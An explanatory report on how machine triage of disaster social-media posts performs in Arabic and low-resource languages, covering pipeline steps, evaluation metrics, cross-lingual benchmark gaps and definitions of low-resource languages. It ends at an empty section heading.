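# Language gaps in NLP and automated disaster triage: Arabic and low-resource languages

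## How emergency posts are sorted by machine

Disaster triage means sorting incoming messages in an emergency so that the most urgent reach responders first. The messages may be calls, texts or public social media posts, and a large disaster produces far more of them than people can read. After two earthquakes struck Türkiye and Syria on February 6, 2023, a team from the Qatar Computing Research Institute and the United Nations Development Programme processed over 94 million tweets within a month (Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring*). Software therefore sorts the messages first, using natural language processing (NLP), a set of methods for analyzing, classifying, translating or producing human language. This software increasingly relies on language models, which have long made more errors in most languages than in English.

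Early systems settled little more than whether a post had anything to do with the disaster. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, trace the move since then toward systems that try to work out what people need, where, who needs it and how urgently. An invented example shows what that involves. A woman on a flooded street in a Lebanese city posts:

المي وصلت للطابق الأول بشارع الجامعة، معنا ولاد، حدا يساعدنا

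A woman posts in dialectal Arabic, "The water has reached the first floor on University Street, we have children with us, someone help us." Dialectal Arabic is the regional spoken language, which people also use for informal writing, and it has no standard spelling. A newspaper would use Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language that Arab countries share but few people speak at home.

### The tools

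The simplest tool is a keyword rule, which flags any post containing a word on a list. Rules are fast and need little computing power, and anyone can see why a post was flagged. But her post does not contain the word "flood", and the form she uses for "help us" (يساعدنا) does not match the noun "help" (مساعدة) that a list would probably contain. Al-Emadi and colleagues found that keyword matching caught 24% of general help requests and 2% of reports of missing people in a test sample of 500 tweets from the Türkiye earthquakes.

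The other two kinds of tool start from a language model, which learns from text through a very long series of predictions. Training software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came:

loss = −Σ log P(token | all the tokens before it)

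A model that gave the right token a 50% chance receives a penalty of about 0.7, while one that gave it a 1% chance receives 4.6. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower the total penalty. Nobody enters a grammar or a dictionary, so the model learns to handle the Lebanese word for water only from text containing it. A large language model (LLM) is trained on very large amounts of text and can classify, translate and write when given instructions.

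A fine-tuned classifier is a language model given further training on labeled examples of one task, in this case posts that people have sorted by hand. In *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this training on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run). The model sorted English disaster tweets into ten categories. It was right 41.8% of the time with instructions alone and 79.6% of the time after fine-tuning on about 53,500 labeled tweets. The fine-tuning adjusted a number of parameters equal to about 2% of the model's total, and the experiment ran on one consumer graphics card. The computing needs are therefore modest, and the harder requirement is labeled posts in the right language, which people have to produce.

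A prompted LLM needs no labeled examples, so it can start sorting posts on the first day of a disaster, in any language the model handles. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs*, Imran, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave six models a tweet and a list of categories with one-line definitions, and asked for only the category name. In the Türkiye test, Mistral-NeMo with a short prompt found 48% of general help requests, twice the share found by keywords. When the team added category descriptions to the prompt, the share fell to 23%.

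### One post, step by step

The system first has to collect the woman's post. The Türkiye team gathered tweets by keywords related to the event, and Alam, Qazi and colleagues (2021) did the same for *HumAID*, the standard English collection of labeled disaster tweets. They then discarded every tweet that Twitter's language tag did not mark as English, because they could not afford to label the rest. For the 2016 earthquake in Ecuador, a Spanish-speaking country, that filter alone left 19,988 of the 172,067 tweets from the affected area.

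A system meant for Arabic would instead keep posts tagged as Arabic, so it would miss Arabic posts that were tagged wrongly. According to *What Language is This?* (2026), language-identification tools make more errors on closely related varieties, such as Syrian and Lebanese Arabic, and often do poorly on social media text. Arabic speakers also often type in Latin letters and digits, which is called Arabizi. *Sexism detection* (2021), a study of Algerian posts, gives the example "rani fer7ana" ("I am happy"). *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) tested four widely used identification tools on text in a script the tools did not expect. Three scored zero on every Slavic language converted from Cyrillic to Latin letters, and all four scored zero on Kazakh in Arabic letters. The study did not test Arabizi, which poses the same problem.

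Cleaning text can do as much damage as filtering it. Before training their classifiers, Alam and colleagues removed all characters outside ASCII, the set that covers unaccented English letters, digits and punctuation. This strips emoji and clutter from English tweets, but it would delete every letter of the woman's post.

**Relevance filter.** Next the system separates informative posts from the rest. *CrisisMMD* (2018), a collection of labeled tweets and images, argues for doing this early because thousands of tweets a minute can arrive during a disaster. The filter is usually a method that takes little computation. Alam and colleagues chose a simple statistical classifier for its speed, and it removed nearly two thirds of the English tweets that reached it. At this step, a language error shows up as a misjudged topic. For example, a post that reports water on the first floor without any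 word for "flood" could be classified as a complaint about plumbing.

Posts that pass the initial filtering get a **humanitarian category**, a label for the kind of information they contain. HumAID uses a typical scheme, in which paid crowd workers sorted 77,196 tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019 into 11 classes.

| HumAID class | What belongs in it | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue, volunteering or donation effort | Help already under way or on offer | 21,278 |
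| Other relevant information | Useful, but fits no other class | 12,144 |
| Sympathy and support | Prayers, thoughts, emotional support | 8,931 |
| Infrastructure and utility damage | Buildings, roads, bridges, power lines | 8,163 |
| Injured or dead people | Reports of casualties | 7,321 |
| Not humanitarian | No information related to aid | 6,305 |
| Caution and advice | Warnings, guidance, tips | 5,404 |
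| Displaced people and evacuations | People who have had to move | 4,036 |
| Requests or urgent needs | Food, water, medical supplies, money and the like | 2,619 |
| Don't know or can't judge | Irrelevant, or impossible to judge because not in English | 560 |
| Missing or found people | Reports of either | 435 |

The woman's post belongs under "requests or urgent needs", a class that makes up 3.4% of the collection, though HumAID's own rules would have put an Arabic post under "don't know or can't judge". The most likely error is to file it under the largest class, "rescue, volunteering or donation effort". Imran and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, put 24% of English requests there, often because it misread a call for help as a report that help was being given. Both kinds of post use much the same words, and the difference can depend on a verb form or a pronoun, so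 a model with a weak grasp of the language would be more likely to confuse them.

Systems judge a post's urgency separately from its content. Entrants in the Incident Streams track, a research competition, first identify the type of information in each tweet and then estimate how critical it is, according to *UCD-CS at TREC 2021 Incident Streams Track* (2021). The labels are low, medium, high and critical, with critical reserved for posts that an officer should see at once, according to *Event-Related Bias Removal for Real-time Disaster Events* (2020). A post rated too low stays in the system but is ranked too far down. A literal translation could cause this error. In Lebanon, the first floor is the one above street level, so an American who reads that water has reached "the first floor" would think it is a whole story lower than it is.

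**Location.** GPS coordinates were missing from 98% of the tweets Alam and colleagues collected, so a tool usually has to find the place in the text, a task called location mention recognition. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (Hameed, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2025) notes that general-purpose tools for finding names have trouble with abbreviations, misspellings and slang. It adds that not every place named in a post is one that was affected. One of its examples names a damaged canal, the dam that feeds it and the province it irrigates, but only the canal needs repair. In the woman's post, a tool may mistake "University Street" for the university, or miss it because Arabic has no capital letters to mark a name. The first Arabic dataset for this task, listed in CrisisNLP's *Resources for Research on Crisis Informatics Topics*, dates only from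 2023.

People read the remaining posts in the order the software ranks them. *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting* (Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto, 2026) adds an earlier stage, in which an LLM rates each claim's plausibility from 1 to 5 against outside estimates of the damage and states its confidence in that rating. Analysts then get separate reports for claims that seem solid and claims that need checking. Their reading time is limited. If a shift can read 200 posts, the post ranked 201st goes unread, as if it had never been collected. *Ranking of Social Media Alerts with Workload Bounds in Emergency Operation Centers* (2018) treats this limit as part of the ranking problem.

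Errors compound across the five automatic steps. If each step handles 90% of real requests correctly and the errors are independent, 59% of those requests come through intact. At 80% per step, only 33% do. In practice, one odd spelling may cause errors at several steps, so the losses overlap and the total is smaller than this calculation suggests. Even so, a modest gap between two languages at each step can become a wide one by the end.

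### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose 1,000 posts arrive and 40 of them are real rescue requests, roughly HumAID's proportion. A classifier produces these counts:

| | Flagged as a request | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real request | 20 | 20 |
| Anything else | 30 | 930 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are real requests, here 20 / (20 + 30) = 0.40. Recall is the share of real requests that the system flags, here 20 / (20 + 20) = 0.50. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.40 × 0.50 / (0.40 + 0.50) = 0.44, and it stays low if either is low.

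Accuracy, the share of all posts handled correctly, is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. A program that never flagged anything would reach 96% but miss all 40 people. Recall on the rescue class is therefore a much better guide than overall accuracy, because a false alarm takes an analyst a few seconds to check, while nobody reads a request that the system has dropped. Still, many false alarms together take up a lot of time. When Han and colleagues prompted Llama without fine-tuning it, recall on requests was 68% but precision was 10%, so nine out of ten flagged posts were not requests. A team with limited reading time would miss real requests among them.

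Averages over classes can hide the same problem. Weighted F1 counts each class by its size, so requests contribute about a thirtieth of the score, whereas macro F1 counts all classes equally. The best model in the original HumAID paper had a weighted F1 of 0.76, and later systems have reached a macro F1 of 0.70 to 0.75, according to *HUMAID-NER* (2026). *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (Ativo, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports a macro F1 on ten of the disasters of 0.64 for GPT-4o with a prompt and 0.68 for a much smaller fine-tuned model. The newer GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.53 for requests or urgent needs, compared with 0.89 for injured or dead people.

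These problems all occur in English, and the models don't cause all of them. The crowd workers who labeled HumAID agreed only moderately, and Han and colleagues argue that some of the classes overlap. A low score in Arabic therefore means little unless it is compared with the English score on the same task.

### The argument in four premises

The case that language gaps cost people help in disasters runs as follows.

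1. Language models do worse in some languages than in others.
2. Scarce data and complex word structure cause this.
3. Triage tools built on the models inherit the weakness.
4. The resulting errors delay help.

A low-resource language has little of the text, labeled data or tools that a given system needs. Whether a language counts as low-resource depends on the task. Arabic, for example, has plenty of news text for training a general model but very few labeled rescue requests. Languages also differ in morphology, the way they build words from smaller meaningful parts. The single Arabic word يساعدنا combines "he", "help" and "us".

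The third premise needs separate evidence, since a model could write clumsy Arabic and still recognize a plea for help. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) provides some evidence. In that study, the urgency labels LLMs assigned changed with the language of an otherwise identical scenario, while human judgments stayed consistent. The fourth premise depends on whether responders act on the queue at all and whether the woman on University Street can also reach them by telephone, neither of which involves the software. If only the second premise were wrong, help would come just as late, but collecting more Arabic text would not fix the delay.

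## How large the accuracy gap is between English and other languages

Language models in late 2026 still do worse in some languages than in English, but the gap varies widely. Anthropic's best public model scores almost the same on an exam in Arabic as in English, while some open-weight models cannot keep a single text intact through a chain of translations that includes Quechua and Guarani. The relevant figure for triage depends on the model a relief agency can run, the language of the posts and what the model has to do with them.

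An accuracy gap between languages means little unless both scores come from the same content. If a classifier does worse on Arabic tweets than on English ones, the Arabic tweets may have been harder, or the people who labeled them may have disagreed more. To avoid this, da Silva and Eicher changed only the language of the passage the model had to read, and kept the question, correct answer, model and prompt fixed (*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, 2026). They used 559 English articles and about 23,000 questions. Across 16 languages, the average gap to English was almost five times the gap to Portuguese (0.077 against 0.016). English seems to have an advantage even over a major European language, so the measured gap depends a good deal on the baseline language.

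The size of the gap also depends on the task. In exam questions, the model picks one of several given answers. In text generation, it writes an answer in the language of the question, and in translation, it conveys the meaning of a text in another language. A multi-step task, such as booking a ticket on a website, requires a series of correct actions. Categorizing a post is most like an exam question because the possible answers are fixed, while summarizing Arabic posts for an English-speaking analyst is largely translation.

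### Exam questions

The gaps are smallest on exams. *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for Anthropic's Claude models, gives results as of November 2026 on Global-MMLU. Global-MMLU is a 42-language version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects such as history, law and medicine. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score. Of the four models, Fable 5.2 is the strongest and Haiku 5.5 is the smallest.

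| Language | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Arabic | 96.6% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Hindi | 96.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 94.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 87.0% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

Fable 5.2 scores about the same in Arabic as in French and Chinese. The 0.4% difference is too small to be meaningful, because Anthropic excluded up to 1.7% of the questions from each score when safety filters blocked them or the model gave no answer. Haiku 5.5's scores differ meaningfully between languages, and its Yoruba score is well below the rest.

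Ratios like these make the gap look smaller than it is. Anthropic gives no absolute scores with them, so assume for illustration that Haiku 5.5 answers 92% of the English questions correctly, which is 8 errors per 100. In Yoruba it would then get 87% of 92%, or 80%, which is 20 errors per 100. A score that is 13% lower means two and a half times as many errors. In general, if a is the English accuracy and r the ratio in the table:

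errors in the language / errors in English = (1 − r × a) / (1 − a)

The more accurate a model is in English, the larger the relative increase in errors that a given ratio of other-language to English accuracy represents. With a ratio of 87%, errors rise by about half if English accuracy is 80%, and they roughly quadruple if it is 96%. At the assumed English accuracy of 92%, Haiku 5.5 would make about 11 errors per 100 in Arabic, about 40% more than in English.

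Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* that most errors on multilingual exams are not language errors. They tested three open-weight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and compared their scores on multilingual and English tests. Scores on a multilingual math test correlated with scores on an English math test at 0.94, and scores on a multilingual knowledge test correlated with scores on an English one at 0.83. Neither multilingual test tracked how users rated the same models' answers (−0.09 and −0.26). These correlations are rough because they rest on only six data points, but the team also sorted one model's errors by hand. On the knowledge test, more than 96% of its errors in Bengali and Chinese came from missing facts rather than from misreading the question.

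Skorobogat and colleagues rightly take this as a criticism of the exams. It is also fairly good news for triage, because a model that fails a question only because it lacks a fact has still understood the question, and sorting rescue requests requires understanding the post but no knowledge of chemistry.

Tests that depend more on close reading show larger gaps. For *MuBench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated 12 standard English tests into as many as 60 other languages. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in subjects such as history, GPT-4o scored on average 2.3 points lower than in English. The gap was 11.2 points on MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one short text follows from another, contradicts it or neither, and 10.4 points on WinoGrande, where it works out what an ambiguous reference in a sentence points to. These two tasks are closer to triage than exam questions are,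 because triage also requires inference from what people write. If someone writes that water has reached the first floor and that there are children in the house, the software has to infer that they are trapped.

GPT-4o is an older model, and part of its loss may be an artifact of the test. Han, Zhang and colleagues gave it instructions in each language and counted an answer only if it matched the expected label exactly, so a correct judgment in slightly different words would have scored zero. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller open-weight model, was given ten worked examples in each language before the MultiNLI questions and lost only 0.9 points. But Gemma 3 27B still scored 8.6 points below its English result with the same kind of help, so examples do not always close the gap. The gap also did not reliably narrow in larger models.

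### Written answers and multi-step tasks

Gaps widen when models have to generate text. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested eight models on 50 questions, using human-written versions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. The models answered in the language of the question, and another model graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness. The average score was 90.7% in English, 76.9% in Kazakh and 74.0% in Mongolian.

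Those gaps, 13.8 points in Kazakh and 16.7 in Mongolian, are far larger than anything in the Claude table for a comparable model, but a single model accounts for more than half of each. Aya Expanse, which was built to cover many languages, fell from 82.3% in English to 15.7% in Kazakh and 4.7% in Mongolian. It often answered in Kyrgyz, which is related to Kazakh. Without it, the average gaps shrink to 6.3 and 8.0 points. Five models trained mainly on English, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, lost an average of 4.0 points in Kazakh and 4.9 in Mongolian. Two Chinese models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, lost an average of 12.0 and 15.9. These figures are rough, because each of the 50 questions is worth two points for any one model and 20 of them concerned Kazakh or Mongolian culture.

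Outside translation, the widest gaps are in agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. For *LOWAGENT*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six websites, including a shop, a railway booking site and a government portal. Each site existed in five languages with the same code and database, and native speakers checked the translations. The table gives each model's success rate on 450 text tasks in English, and the change in percentage points in the other four languages.

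| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | −1.5 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | −6.6 | −7.3 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | −8.9 | −11.2 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | −10.4 | −14.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.9% | −12.2 | −9.8 | −11.1 | −18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | −11.6 | −16.0 | −12.7 | −34.5 |

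The last three are open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B completed about 6% of its Amharic tasks. Among the closed models, the newer GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-5.6 Luna in every language except Amharic, so newer models do not always have smaller gaps.

Small weaknesses have larger effects in multi-step tasks, as they do across the successive steps of triage. In one Bengali shopping task, an agent plainly understood most of the request and found the right product, but it skipped the price filter and chose an item that cost too much.

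Monjur and colleagues ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting and included no flagship models, so the table provides little evidence about the best systems. *BabelArena* (2026) did test five frontier models, as agents, and all five completed fewer tasks in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. On one set of tasks, the low-resource versions also used 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens as the English ones, which made each task more expensive. Other obstacles can affect agents more than language does. When the LOWAGENT sites displayed a cookie notice and an advertisement, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's success rate fell from around 80% to below 20% in every language, including English.

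The accuracy gap depends on difficulty as well as length. *XLGoBench* (2026) tested models on algorithmic puzzles of varying complexity. Models scored close to 100% in all languages on the simple versions, and gaps appeared only at intermediate complexity, with the largest in Tamil and Telugu. A test that is too easy can therefore miss a gap.

### Translation

Two translation studies from early 2026 seem to contradict each other. Skorobogat and colleagues, the critics of multilingual exams, propose round-trip translation as a better test of language ability. A model translates an English text through four other languages in turn and back into English, and a second model compares the result with the original. Each text starts with 100 points and loses 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as an invented fact. A text needs at least 80 points to pass, so one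 critical error fails it. The benchmark has 200 texts and eight chains of languages. The table gives the share of texts that passed.

| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 94.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0% | 81.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 89.5% | 82.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 43.0% | 1.3% |
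| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 81.3% | 57.7% | 1.0% |

Scores fall sharply in the last column partly because each text goes through five translations, and a mistake in one usually survives the rest. The low-resource column averages two chains, one through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic and one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Gemini 3 Flash passed 78.5% of texts on the African chain. If each translation had the same independent chance of spoiling a text, about 95% of texts would have come through each one. On the South American chain, where 40.0% passed, the equivalent figure is roughly 83%, though Quechua and Guarani presumably caused most of the failures. DeepSeek V3.2-Exp's result is poor even after allowing for accumulated errors. The test also doesn't measure Arabic separately, since it appears only as one of the languages in the African chain.

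Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, found almost no gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. Four models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2, translated 22 leaflets on vaccines and cancer from English into eight languages and back. An automatic measure scored how close the result was in meaning to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Spanish 0.954. Low-resource languages averaged 0.952 and high-resource ones 0.948, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team contrasts this with a 2024 study by Brewster and colleagues, in which ChatGPT and Google Translate made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish or Portuguese.

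Progress between 2024 and 2026 is probably real, but Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish that the languages are now equal. Their measure of meaning can miss a wrong dose, or the difference between "take" and "do not take". When they compared the output with professional translations instead, the low-resource languages did significantly worse (0.837 against 0.879 on another automatic scale). The leaflets are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. However, shuffling the sentences made no significant difference in 83% of the model-language combinations, which suggests that memorization was not the main reason for the high scores.

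The leaflet results contradict the round-trip results less than they seem to. The leaflets are formal, carefully edited texts, and they went through one foreign language rather than four. Haitian Creole and Tagalog are also probably easier for these models than Quechua or Guarani. The scoring differed too. A single reversed instruction barely changes a similarity score but would fail a text in the round-trip test. An agency could reasonably use these models to draft a cholera leaflet in Haitian Creole for a human translator to check. But the study did not test whether the models can understand what frightened people write in Haitian Creole, because it always started from English and the only Creole the models had to read was a finished translation.

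### When the test is at fault

Some published gaps come from the test rather than the model. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, checked MGSM, a widely used set of 250 grade-school math problems that human translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and only 80.0% in French. It is unexpected for a model to do worse in French than in Swahili, and the cause had little to do with the model.

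Translation had changed some of the problems. The German version of one asked how many girls were in the scouts, while the English asked how many were not, and in another, Tuesday had become Thursday. The scoring program also misread numbers. French writers may write two thousand as 2.000, which the program read as 2, and it could not process the Bengali digits that some models used. After the team corrected the questions and the way the program read numbers, most of the gaps closed without any change to the models.

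| Model and language | Points behind English, original test | Points behind English, corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, French | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 53.2 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Swahili | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Swahili | 22.0 | 18.4 |

Reading the numbers correctly raised GPT-5's French score by 10.0 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. The English score rose by 2.0 points because the team also fixed unclear questions in the original English.

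Translation errors like these nearly always lower the model's score in the other language, such as French or Bengali, without affecting its English score, so tests translated from English tend to overstate the gap. The exam behind the Claude table may have the same problem, since Peter and colleagues cite earlier work that found translation errors distorting a Spanish version of MMLU.

In the last two rows, the smaller models still trailed by 12 and 18 points in Swahili on a clean test, so the gap probably comes from the models themselves. The strong models' near-perfect scores also call for caution. Once a model gets 99% of grade-school problems right in every language, the test has no room left to show a difference, and the team warns that harder tests might still reveal one.

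Bad translation probably explains little of the 13% of its English score that Haiku 5.5 lost in Yoruba in 2026. All four Claude models in the table answered the same Yoruba questions, apart from the small share left out of each score, and Fable 5.2 lost only 1.5%. If many of the questions had been impossible to understand, Fable 5.2 would have lost more. This is only a rough estimate, because a strong model can sometimes guess what a badly translated question was meant to ask. For example, most models solved the problem with the wrong weekday.

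In the other tests, humans translated the Kazakh and Mongolian questions, and the round-trip test needs no translated questions. Translation errors are a greater risk in MuBench, because GPT-4o translated its questions. However, human reviewers checked about 2,000 items in each of 17 languages, and their average score for preserving the meaning was 4.995 out of 5 for Arabic and 4.10 for Japanese. Mistranslation is therefore unlikely to lower Arabic scores on MuBench much, but it may account for some of the gap between Japanese and English.

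### The gap by model, language and task

The accuracy gap depends heavily on the model, especially in the languages with the least data. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages. In Thai, Swahili and Zulu, the proprietary models averaged between 79% and 84%, while no open-source or specialized medical model scored above 60%. Qwen3-32B, the best of those overall, scored 21.7 points lower in these three languages than in English and five other major languages. Scores for the middle half of the models spanned 8.5 points in English, 24.9 in Swahili and 44.4 in Zulu. An agency that picks a model by its English score could still get poor accuracy in Zulu.

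Open-weight models have the widest gaps, but they are useful in disaster response because a team can run them on its own machines when the network is down or when messages are too sensitive to send to an outside company. The gap is narrowing, at least in translation. In *M-GATE* (2026), the average score for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases, and the best recent models reached about 0.74. High-resource languages rose only from 0.82 to 0.85, partly because they had little room left to improve.

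Language models perform relatively well in standard written Arabic. On exams, the strongest models do about as well in Arabic as in French. Relative to its English score, Haiku 5.5, a small model, scores about one percentage point lower in Arabic than in French. In the medical study, the four models' translations agreed with each other more closely in Arabic than in any other language. Exam scores in Hindi and Bengali are slightly lower, but small models can still lose 10 points or more in these languages on agent tasks. Most models perform poorly in Yoruba, Amharic, Quechua and Guarani, and even Gemini 3 Flash performs poorly in Quechua and Guarani.

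The accuracy gap can vary by task, even for the same model. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 86.5 on science questions in English and 86.1 in the low-resource languages. On questions about a passage, it scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in the low-resource languages. The passage test is the better guide to triage because the answers have to come from the passage rather than from the model's training.

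So the first premise is close to false for a top model answering exam questions in standard Arabic, and plainly true for a small open-weight model working in Amharic. Most real deployments will fall between the two.

### From exam questions to emergency posts

Exam questions poorly represent messages from people in danger. They are written in full sentences, an editor has probably checked them, and the right answer is among the options. They usually contain enough context to make up for one unfamiliar word, as the weekday error showed. The woman on University Street wrote 11 words, and only one of them, a dialect word for water, indicates a flood. If the model misreads that word, little in the rest of the post will correct the error. A high score in standard written Arabic does not show that the model knows the word, which is why separate dialect benchmarks exist.

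The nearest evidence on informal writing comes from the round-trip test, in which a fifth of the texts used slang, idioms and casual language. Gemini 3 Flash passed 87.2% of all texts but 80.3% of the informal ones. Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning, fell from 73.8% to 45.0%, and GPT-OSS-120B from 41.9% to 7.8%. Informal text was the hardest category on average. However, researchers selected these English texts by hand, so the results don't show how well models handle messages typed in distress, with typos and missing vowels. Anthropic advises submitting text in its native script for the best results, but people who write Arabic in Latin letters can't be expected to switch scripts when calling for help.

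The exam conditions were also generous because Anthropic ran the Claude models at maximum effort, the setting that lets them reason longest before answering. A system that has to read every post in a large disaster will probably use a smaller model, less reasoning or both. Haiku 5.5's results are therefore a more realistic guide than Fable 5.2's, though they may still be too favorable.

Finally, an average over all questions does not show which ones the model got wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, 40 of which are real rescue requests, a 0.4-percentage-point fall in accuracy means only four extra errors. If all four are requests that the system would have caught in English, recall on requests falls by 10 percentage points.

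## What makes a language low-resource, and how scarce data causes errors

The languages in which models do worst, such as Yoruba and Quechua, have millions of speakers but little text online. This is consistent with the claim that scarce data causes the accuracy gap. But researchers disagree about what has to be scarce for the term "low-resource" to apply. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) surveyed research papers that use the term and found that 65% applied it to a language, 27% to a task or subject with few labeled examples, and 12% to an experiment that created a shortage on purpose. Some papers used it in more than one of these ways.

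Triage systems depend on four kinds of resources, and a language can have plenty of one and almost none of another. A general model learns a language from raw text. A classifier also needs labeled task data, such as posts already sorted into categories. Collecting and locating posts requires tools such as dictionaries, language-identification software and lists of place names. Developers also need test sets, which are labeled examples kept aside to measure errors. Without a test set, nobody knows how many rescue requests a system misses.

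The number of speakers is a poor guide to any of these. Cherokee has about 2,000 speakers and Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000, yet Cherokee is rated higher for digital support.

### The six classes

In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes that researchers still use. They measured raw text by the number of Wikipedia pages and labeled data by the number of datasets in two large catalogs. They counted datasets rather than individual examples because tasks differ widely in how many examples they need. At the time, a competitive translation system needed millions of examples, and a question-answering system about 100,000.

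| Class | What the languages have | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | Virtually no text or labeled data | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labeled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, Hopefuls | A few labeled datasets | Zulu, Irish, Maltese | 19 | 0.3 billion |
| 3, Rising Stars | Much text, too little labeled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
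| 4, Underdogs | Nearly as much text as class 5, less labeled data | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, Winners | Large amounts of both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The bottom two classes contain 97% of the languages. Arabic is one of the seven languages in class 5, but it may still lack the data a triage system needs. A dataset of parsed newspaper sentences raises a language's count as much as a dataset of labeled rescue requests.

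### Shares of the web

Arabic looks less well supplied when measured by its share of web text. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the shares of six languages in an early 2025 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. It also reports tests of small and medium-sized open-weight models. The table includes the results for one of these, Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions about a passage and on instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

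| Language | Share of the crawl | English text per unit of text in this language | Reading | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.37% | 1 | 92.6% | 87.6% |
| Spanish | 4.64% | 9 | 89.6% | 56.6% |
| French | 4.52% | 10 | 90.9% | 61.5% |
| Arabic | 0.66% | 66 | 87.0% | 50.1% |
| Hindi | 0.20% | 217 | 69.1% | 49.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.0009% | 48,000 | 29.7% | 17.8% |

Reading scores don't fall in proportion to the amount of text. Arabic has a 66th of the English share, and the model loses less than 6 points. Hindi has about a third of the Arabic share, and the model loses 23 points. In Yoruba, it scores little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Perhaps a model needs a certain amount of text to read a language well and gains little from more, but six languages are too few to establish that.

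The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) compares each language's number of speakers with its number of web addresses. English accounts for nearly half of all addresses. Languages of low- and middle-income countries have few addresses relative to their number of speakers, even when they have hundreds of millions. Addresses are a rough measure because one may lead to a book and another to a single line of text. English also has a disproportionate share of the high-quality text that developers use to build leading models, according to Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

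Arabic can correctly be called medium-resource or low-resource, depending on the kind of data considered. Ojewale and colleagues call it medium-resource because they go by web text, while crisis researchers call it low-resource because they need labeled emergency posts and have few in Arabic.

### How scarcity leads to errors

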